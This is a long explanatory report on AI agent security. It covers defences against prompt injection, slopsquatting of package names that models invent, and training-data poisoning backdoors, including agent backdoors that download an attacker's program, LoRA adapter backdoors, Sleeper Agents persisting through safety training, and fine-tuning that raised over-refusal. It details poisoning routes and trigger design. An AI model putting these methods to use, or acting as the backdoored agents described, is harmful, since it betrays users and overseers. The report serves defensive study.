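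The obvious remedy for two cues that always agree is training data in which they disagree, such as tool results containing requests in a user's style that the model must not follow. SecAlign, the hardening method mentioned earlier, trains on pairs of roughly this kind, but it can teach a new shortcut. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 school maths problems, each preceded by one worked example. Its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the original model, because it often answered the example instead of the question. The SecAlign training data consisted of single-turn tasks, and Shilov and colleagues think the model learned their format along with the intended lesson. They expect more varied data to help.

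### Building the roles into the model

Another approach gives the model a signal about the source that no text can imitate. ASIDE, for example, rotates the embeddings of untrusted tokens, so the same word enters the model as a different list of numbers depending on where it came from. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the model lost the ability to call tools. Three of these researchers had helped create ASIDE, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

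Their own design changes the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The harness labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template. Each head then learns a gate for each pair of labels, and the weight it gives to an earlier token j becomes

weightⱼ ∝ σ(g) × exp(scoreⱼ)

where scoreⱼ is the head's usual score for that token and σ(g) is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. If a head would have divided its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the untrusted text. For gpt-oss-20b, this adds only 18,432 learned numbers to a model with about 21 billion.

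The researchers attacked each version with a model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a SecAlign version and 10% against the version with gates. An attacker with full access to the weights could still reach a 50% success rate against the version with gates, but this took about three times as much computation as against the other two versions.

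Shilov and colleagues also used the role probes. With the gates, the probes identified tool results much more accurately and gave planted commands lower user scores. This is the closest work so far to a direct intervention on role confusion, but the gates also change many other things in the model, and the researchers describe the link between role perception and robustness only as a correlation.

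The gates can make a model worse at its tasks. On one benchmark of agent tasks, Llama 3.3 completed 18.3% with the gates and 33.7% without them, although it did about as well or better on the other benchmarks. A model that attends less to planted commands is also less likely to warn the user about them. When gpt-oss-20b had to summarise emails and report any injections, it reported 3.1% of the injections with the gates and 11.0% without them.

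*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data the same way and doesn't enforce a separation between them. If the proof is right, better training can't bring the attack success rate of today's models to zero. The proof doesn't establish how low the rate could go, which matters more to operators.

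The gates also depend on the harness to label what is trusted. Most of the agent tests treated a whole tool result as untrusted, so the gates couldn't have separated a real author's name from a forged one. Some tasks also require the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, as when a user asks it to install a program by following the README. The agent then needs to know which of those instructions the user meant to authorise, and a label on the source doesn't show this.

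## Package names that models invent

Code models have a learned tendency to produce names of software packages that sound right, whether or not the packages exist. An attacker who can predict a nonexistent name can publish a hostile package under it and wait for a model to recommend it. Exploiting role confusion requires getting text into the model's context, but this attack requires access to neither the context nor the training data.

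A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs with a single command, usually from the PyPI registry for Python or the npm registry for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Installing a package can run its code immediately, with the permissions of the person or agent that gave the command.

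### Why the names sound right

Suppose the maintainer asks the example agent to modernise some code written with React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. Two real tools for this are jscodeshift and react-codemod. A model may instead output "react-codeshift". No package had that name until January 2026. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, thinks a model blended the two real names.

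A model generates package names the same way it generates other text, by picking plausible tokens without checking a registry. For example, "shift" is a plausible continuation of "react-code", whether or not a package called "react-codeshift" exists. The most likely name for a popular package is usually the real one, because it appears so often in the training data. Obscure or recent packages appear rarely or not at all, so the model relies mostly on the general pattern of such names.

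Making a model less random doesn't reliably reduce invented package names, because the invented name is often the model's most probable output. When *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) restricted four models to their more probable tokens, the share of invented names rose slightly.

People make some of the same mistakes. Python code that uses the package scikit-learn refers to it as "sklearn", so developers try to install "sklearn". *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that a placeholder under that name gets about 1.7 million downloads a month. Churilov suggests that models from different companies learn the same error from tutorials that use such informal names.

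### Why repetition matters

An invented package name is worth registering if the model repeats it whenever someone asks a common question, because an attacker can find it by asking the model the same questions. If the model invented a different name every time, the attacker wouldn't know which names to register. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025, from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled package names.

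In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% didn't exist. These included 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models (all versions of GPT) and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model told a user to install a package that didn't exist.

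The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can easily find the names that recur by repeating the prompt. However, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, so most names could reach only one model's users.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, and in November he checked their package names against the live registries. He counted a name as invented if it didn't exist when the model produced it.

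| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | All names invented | Answers with an invented name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

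Churilov concludes that these models are about as good as the commercial models of 2024 and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier. The comparison with 2024 is rough because he took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists. GPT-5.4-mini refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which lowers the figure in the last column.

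Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of which have fewer than two billion parameters. People run models of this size on their own computers, often to keep their code private.

Evidence conflicts on whether newer models invent the same package names as each other. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 47 invented names among 403 Python modules from five newer models, and concluded that most were one-off mistakes. Churilov found 104 names that all five of his models invented. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in his data, but 42% of the occurrences (2,699 of 6,363). So most invented names may well be one-offs while a small group causes much of the risk.

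An attacker couldn't register all 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm where only the section's owner can publish, and PyPI blocks some names. PyPI's security team said only 41 names on an earlier version of the list could be registered. Churilov ran each prompt once per model, so nobody can tell from his data whether the 43% repetition rate still holds.

### Do agents check before they install?

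An agent that searches the registry before installing anything might avoid most of the problem. Churilov didn't test agents, but Bagmar and Saraf did. They put the wrong names in the project's documentation themselves, so their results measure how well agents catch a wrong name, not how often agents invent one.

None of the four harnesses tested looked up packages automatically. The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run but sometimes missed plausible variants, such as a real name without its hyphen. In one case, an agent installed a known misspelling and, when asked afterwards, fully described the checks it had skipped.

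The harness mattered as much as the model. In a test where the documentation pointed to an untrusted package server on the same computer, one model caught the attack in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another. When the server had an outside address, the second harness did better. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that is careful in one product will be careful in another.

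### Demonstrations and recorded attacks

In the best-known demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept giving in place of the real huggingface_hub. The package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the wrong install command into the documentation of one of its projects (Root.cz, *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*).

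Invented names can also spread through shared agent instructions. Eriksen traced react-codeshift to 47 model-written skills that someone added to a public repository in October 2025, apparently without review. Two of them told agents to run the nonexistent package. Other people copied the skills, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Agents can then read the name in their context, so a model no longer has to invent it.

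Eriksen registered the name himself on 14 January with a harmless package. Mirrors and security scanners download almost anything new on the first day, but after that the package still got one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills. That is a reasonable guess, but his chart shows only 12 such downloads over five days, and it's impossible to tell from download counts whether an agent, a person or another scanner was responsible.

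An August 2026 demonstration provides stronger evidence that agents will fetch a package with a newly registered name. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered an unclaimed package name that already appeared in documentation written for agents. Within an hour, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server. The article doesn't establish that a model invented the name, but an attacker could use an invented name in the same way.

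Criminals have published malware under such names at least once. In October 2025, the security company Koi Security exposed an npm campaign it called PhantomRaven, which stole developers' credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* gives the totals as 126 packages and 86,434 downloads. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, according to Koi, the attacker deliberately chose names that models invent.

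The malware is well documented, but the role of language models is less certain. Koi inferred the attacker's reasoning from the package names, and the download totals don't show how many victims got a name from a model. If each package drew the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen considers normal, mirrors and scanners would account for roughly 7,600 to 12,600 of the downloads. New versions probably drew more of these automated downloads.

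Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed. He didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some owners may be researchers or defenders. His list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. People registered those names no more often than the rest, but the study could have detected only a large increase. He also found at least 23 suggested names under which the registries had previously removed malware. Few people seem to be exploiting invented names for now, but an attacker needs little money to start, since Churilov's whole search cost about $1,160.

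### What still works once someone owns the name

The simplest control is to look up the package name in the registry and refuse to install the package if the name doesn't exist. This catches a name the model made up, but fails once an attacker registers that name, because the lookup then succeeds. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four names that a recent paper gave as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, while tabula is an unrelated tool for formatting text.

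A waiting period blocks packages published within, say, the last 30 days. It gives security companies time to find malware, and it would stop an attacker who registers a name and attacks immediately, but an attacker can also wait until the period ends. People registered 24 of the names that Churilov never published, the last of them 153 days after 30 April. By 7 November, even that package was 38 days old, so a 30-day rule would no longer have blocked any of the 24. Scanners can also be slow to find malware, and some PhantomRaven packages went undetected for weeks. A waiting period also wouldn't block tabula, whose last release was in 2012.

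A lock file pins every package a project uses to an exact version and usually records a hash, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. As with pinned MCP servers, this helps only if the first version was safe. Once the agent has added a hostile package, every later installation fetches it again. Lock files also don't help with commands that download a package and run it without adding it to the project, like those in Eriksen's skills.

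An allowed list, which names the packages an agent may install, still works after an attacker registers an invented name, because publishing a package doesn't add it to the list. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and say they need constant updating. A list that admits any package with enough downloads might have included huggingface-cli and would certainly include sklearn, so a person should confirm that each package is the intended one and comes from the right publisher. A practical rule for the example agent would be to install freely from the list and ask the maintainer about anything else, showing the package's publisher and age.

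The harness has to enforce these rules. Bagmar and Saraf found that a security instruction in the prompt helped only with the danger it named. An instruction to check for vulnerable versions raised detection from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10, but agents also need to check names and sources. A fixed program that checked all three before installation closed most of the gap. *YUL* (2026) describes a check that runs earlier, when the agent adds a package to the project's list of dependencies. This check also covers automated build files, which can name a package without any install command.

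Developers can also reduce the number of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on its valid answers, which cut the rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving a model a list of relevant real packages has a smaller downside, and it lowered the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in the 2026 test of eight models. Both methods leave some invented names, so an operator would still need the allowed list and should run installations in a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys.

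### Guessed addresses and insecure code

Models also guess the addresses of GitHub projects. Each address includes the owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to download a project. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent, popular projects. An attacker can register some of these wrong addresses and put instructions for the agent there.

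The researchers tested this attack on released coding assistants. Depending on the product, the assistant fetched their copy in 7 to 20 of 20 runs, and the whole attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of runs. On three other agents, the attack used guessed skill names and succeeded in 40% to 100% of runs, though each rate comes from only ten runs. The coding tests centred on one project whose owner has an obscure name, so the rates for other projects could be much lower. An agent can avoid guessing by searching for the project and showing the user the owner before downloading anything.

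Insecure coding habits are another default that outsiders can exploit. Spracklen and colleagues cite research that found early code models produced code with common, serious weaknesses 40% of the time. That figure is several years old and shouldn't be applied to current models. To exploit such a habit, an attacker has to find a running program that contains the mistake, but doesn't need to register a package.

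## Hidden triggers planted in training data: the 250-document experiments

Models learn some habits by accident, such as inventing package names or judging a speaker by writing style. An outsider can also plant a habit on purpose by adding examples to the training data, which security researchers call data poisoning. A false page in a company wiki affects an answer only when a search retrieves it, whereas a poisoned training example changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the effect.

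### Backdoors and the routes into training

The best-studied aim of data poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is in the context. A trigger can be a rare string of characters, an ordinary phrase, or a condition such as the user's country. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, express the attacker's goal as finding weights that minimise

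L_clean + λ × L_backdoor

where L_clean is the model's error on ordinary examples, L_backdoor is how far its output on triggered examples falls short of what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the backdoor counts. Keeping the first term low makes the model look normal in tests, and keeping the second low makes the trigger reliable.

If the example agent had a backdoor, a stranger could activate it by posting an issue that contained nothing suspicious except the trigger. The issue would contain no commands or false information, so a guardrail that scans for planted instructions would have nothing to detect.

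Outsiders can reach both the web text used in pre-training and the much smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. Anyone can also fine-tune an open-weight model, with full control over the added training, and publish the result.

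### Seventy-two poisoned models

Earlier research on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether an attacker needs close to that many.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each combination and repeated every run with three random seeds, which gives 8 × 3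 × 3 = 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on such documents can learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

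They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

The experiments compared the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

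Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is.

| Model | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

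The poisoned documents' share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on all of them.

### Why the count matters more than the share

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poison by clean text.

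The researchers checked the result with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, by continuing the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered across batches, so this exception is unlikely to protect anyone.

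The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these runs is

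success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. (The formula puts the number itself well below the 50 to 90 they measured, so it is a better guide to the trend.) The training settings mattered more. When the researchers made each update of the weights 16 times smaller, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

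*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar figure for other models. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) produced a success rate above 90%.

Collecting more training data therefore doesn't make a backdoor harder to plant. It may make planting one easier, because a larger dataset draws on more sources that outsiders can write to.

### A theory based on the share

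A theory from September 2026 might seem to contradict this, because it uses the poisoned share throughout. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poisoning damages a model's general quality. Let ε be the poisoned share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. In their own training runs, they found that

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where the exponent a was not a whole number. This surprised them, because they could prove that a should normally be 2. A small poisoned share moves the learned weights by a distance proportional to ε. If the error is shaped like a smooth bowl around the best weights, moving a short distance from the bottom raises it by the square of that distance. Halving the poison should then cut the damage to a quarter.

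Halder and colleagues explain the fractional exponent by heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects a learner from poison, but the learner also learns less from the rare clean ones. Balancing these two losses gives a fractional exponent. In their simplified model, the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of quantities to be learned grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q if there is far more data than that. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so removing nine tenths of the poison would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second.

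The simplified model is a kind of linear regression, and Halder and colleagues present its connection to language models as a hypothesis. They also studied a different effect from Souly and colleagues. The share determines how much a model's general quality suffers, while the count determines whether it learns a specific response to a trigger. The two results are fairly consistent. If the power law holds for shares as small as 0.00016%, far below those Halder and colleagues tested, 250 documents would do almost no general damage, and Souly's poisoned models did behave normally without the trigger. A developer who watches only for a drop in general quality would therefore miss the backdoor.

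### Getting planted text into a training set

In these experiments, the 250 documents were already in the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them there. One way is to find a dataset that lists web addresses instead of storing the content, buy an expired site on the list, and change what it shows. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, repeats an earlier estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large web dataset, in this way would cost about $60.

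Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a cheaper route, public comment sections. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found them on 3.4%. They then simulated planted comments without posting anything on real sites. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of an open training dataset, Dolma 3. The probability that a comment on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

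0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues allow for lower rates and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

But this calculation includes pages without comments, which an attacker can skip. Counting only pages with comments, the probability is about 4%, and about 6,300 pages would be enough. The true number is probably higher, because some sites require a login or review comments before publishing them, and no crawler visits every page. The planted comments were also only about 38 words long, so 250 of them might not have the effect of 250 full documents.

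Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and whether planted text survives this step depends partly on its content. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. The gibberish backdoor may therefore be easier to keep out than false statements in ordinary prose.

### Surviving later training

A planted behaviour also has to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. Clean fine-tuning was more effective. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This lowered the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo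 after about 100 examples, and to nearly zero in Pythia.

That last test favoured the defender because the training taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. The refusal backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also stopped working after clean training on pairs of better and worse answers, and those pairs were about harmlessness, which the backdoor attacked. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't count on such a match.

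In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's own staff would supply in the course of their work.

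The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents contained sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical texts, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that stated the rule as a fact. The table shows results for this second type after all the clean training. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

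| Model | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates for single attempts are lower. If all prompts were equally likely to set off the backdoor, 92.7% over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that many people use all day.

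Sample conversations were much less effective, with rates of 3.2% and 0.0% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned pattern of conversation but doesn't correct a false fact, which the agent can still act on later. This is worrying partly because prose is harder to filter than transcripts.

This experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250-document study. In a single training run with only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents. A similar number of poisoned tokens therefore produced a reliable gibberish backdoor before further training in Souly's study, but only a weak agent backdoor after further training in this one. Hu and colleagues didn't test the much stronger file-path trigger at such low rates.

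It's unclear whether larger models keep more of the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues found that they do, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted text favouring one company over its rival. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. One possible explanation is that Graf's poison had no trigger. Ordinary chat data may well affect how a model compares two companies, but it contains no examples of how to respond to a secret string. The models in both studies were also tiny by current standards.

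Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the 250-document claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. But the result does undermine the reassuring argument that the amount of clean data would protect large models from poisoning.

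### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model has no backdoor because it behaves well after safety training. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves during fine-tuning, so the experiment is not evidence about what outsiders can do through the web.

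### Backdoors in downloadable adapters

Many people who customise an open model publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that users add to the original weights. The most common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the adapter's rank is 16, B and A together hold 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W.

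In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether such a small file can hold a backdoor. He trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify prompts as injections or harmless, as a guardrail does. He then added injections that were labelled "harmless" and preceded by a reference to one particular RFC (a numbered internet standard). Ten such examples among 546 clean ones had almost no effect. With 20, the attack succeeded 73% of the time on average, and with 25 it succeeded 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%. Anyone who knew the phrase could get injections past a guardrail that used this adapter.

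The trigger was broader than the phrase in the training examples. References to any RFC set off the backdoor 96% of the time, but references to other standards did so only 17% of the time, even in sentences with the same structure. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to citations in general. On a small Llama model, the same training data produced a backdoor that responded to almost any prefix starting with the word "per". A defender therefore can't predict from one model what will set off a backdoor in another, even if both were trained on the same data.

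One of Lelle's two methods for detecting poisoned adapters adds many different phrases to test prompts and looks for unusual changes in the answers. It separated 34 poisoned and clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned ones without false alarms. With a different trigger, made of common words, one of the method's two statistics failed completely.

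The other method measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the network, without running the model. It also separated the original adapters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 (guessing would score 0.5), but scored only 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.56 on the Llama model. Other statistics worked on Llama, but a defender would have to train clean and poisoned adapters for each base model to find out which ones work for it. Lelle tested both methods on one task with adapters he had made himself, so the perfect scores probably overstate how well either would do on a public model hub.

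### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

A general detector would be possible if different backdoors worked the same way inside the model. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a common mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor, they gave a clean model and a backdoored version the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five of about 65,000 features appeared on the lists of at least two of three quite different backdoors.

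The researchers then changed these features directly. Suppressing one of them lowered the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the mood of a text, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice to users in a particular country. They had not used either backdoor to find the features. Strengthening another feature produced the wrong mood judgements on 89% of prompts with no trigger. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. The overlap was weaker for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, where suppressing a single feature lowered the success rate by at most 42%.

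The method is still a modest detector. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Because it classifies prompts rather than models, it may flag a trigger when one arrives, but it can't certify in advance that a model has no backdoor.

The features may be more useful during training. Blocking them while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data cut the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. With one Gemma model, though, blocking them barely affected the harmful-advice backdoor. Nobody has yet thoroughly tested the method against attackers who know about it and design their poison to use other features.

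### Broad effects of narrow training data

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data doesn't cover, whether or not anyone intended it. Mahmoud and colleagues' model with the country backdoor had learned only to give bad advice, yet it also complied readily with openly harmful requests. Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment". After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. It also refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. Someone who downloads an adapter for one task should also test the model on other tasks, because even an honest description of the adapter may leave out such side effects.

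### What a buyer of a model can check

Someone who downloads an open model or adapter has the weights and can try any input, but they can't see the training data and usually can't verify who made the file or how. The table lists the checks available to them.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing the file's hash with the publisher's | That nobody has altered the file since publication | Anything the publisher put in or inherited |
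| Standard benchmarks | Ordinary ability | Most backdoors, since poisoned models score about as well as clean ones |
| Adding many phrases to test prompts | A backdoor whose trigger resembles one of the phrases | Many other triggers |
| Statistics on the weights | An adapter unlike known clean ones | Adapters for models on which nobody has calibrated the test |
| Monitoring activations | Some triggers, as they arrive | A backdoor that hasn't yet met its trigger |

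Guessing the trigger without a clue is hopeless, because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. Broad triggers like Lelle's are easier to guess, but the buyer still has to think of RFCs.

A customer who uses a closed model through a company's service can check even less. They can send prompts, but they can't compare model files or examine weights or activations, so they depend on what the developer reports about its data and tests.

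Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was. If the example agent could contact only a few approved servers, a backdoor that downloads a program from the attacker's server would fail. The restriction wouldn't stop a backdoor that makes the agent write slightly insecure code, because the maintainer asked it to write code.

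## Enforcing trust outside the model: CaMeL

Checking an agent's actions before they run works regardless of what misled the model, but a check based only on the action often can't tell a harmful call from a harmless one. CaMeL, the data-flow tracking system that Choi and colleagues tested against forged data, gives the check a record of where each part of the action came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced the system, which comes from Google DeepMind. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label attached to a value.

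### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which he proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and calls the tools, and only a quarantined model without tools reads outside text. A command planted in that text can at worst produce a wrong answer.

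In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, in a restricted version of Python, before the agent has read anything. The model has to write code for tool results it will never see, so the tool descriptions must specify what those results look like. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model like a function and requires a particular type of answer, such as an email address.

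The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which values were computed from which others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

### Sending Bob a document

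Debenedetti and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the privileged model's program might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
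document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. An attacker who can edit the notes could get that model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In the plain dual-LLM pattern, all five lines would then run as written and send the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model made no mistake and received no suspicious input.

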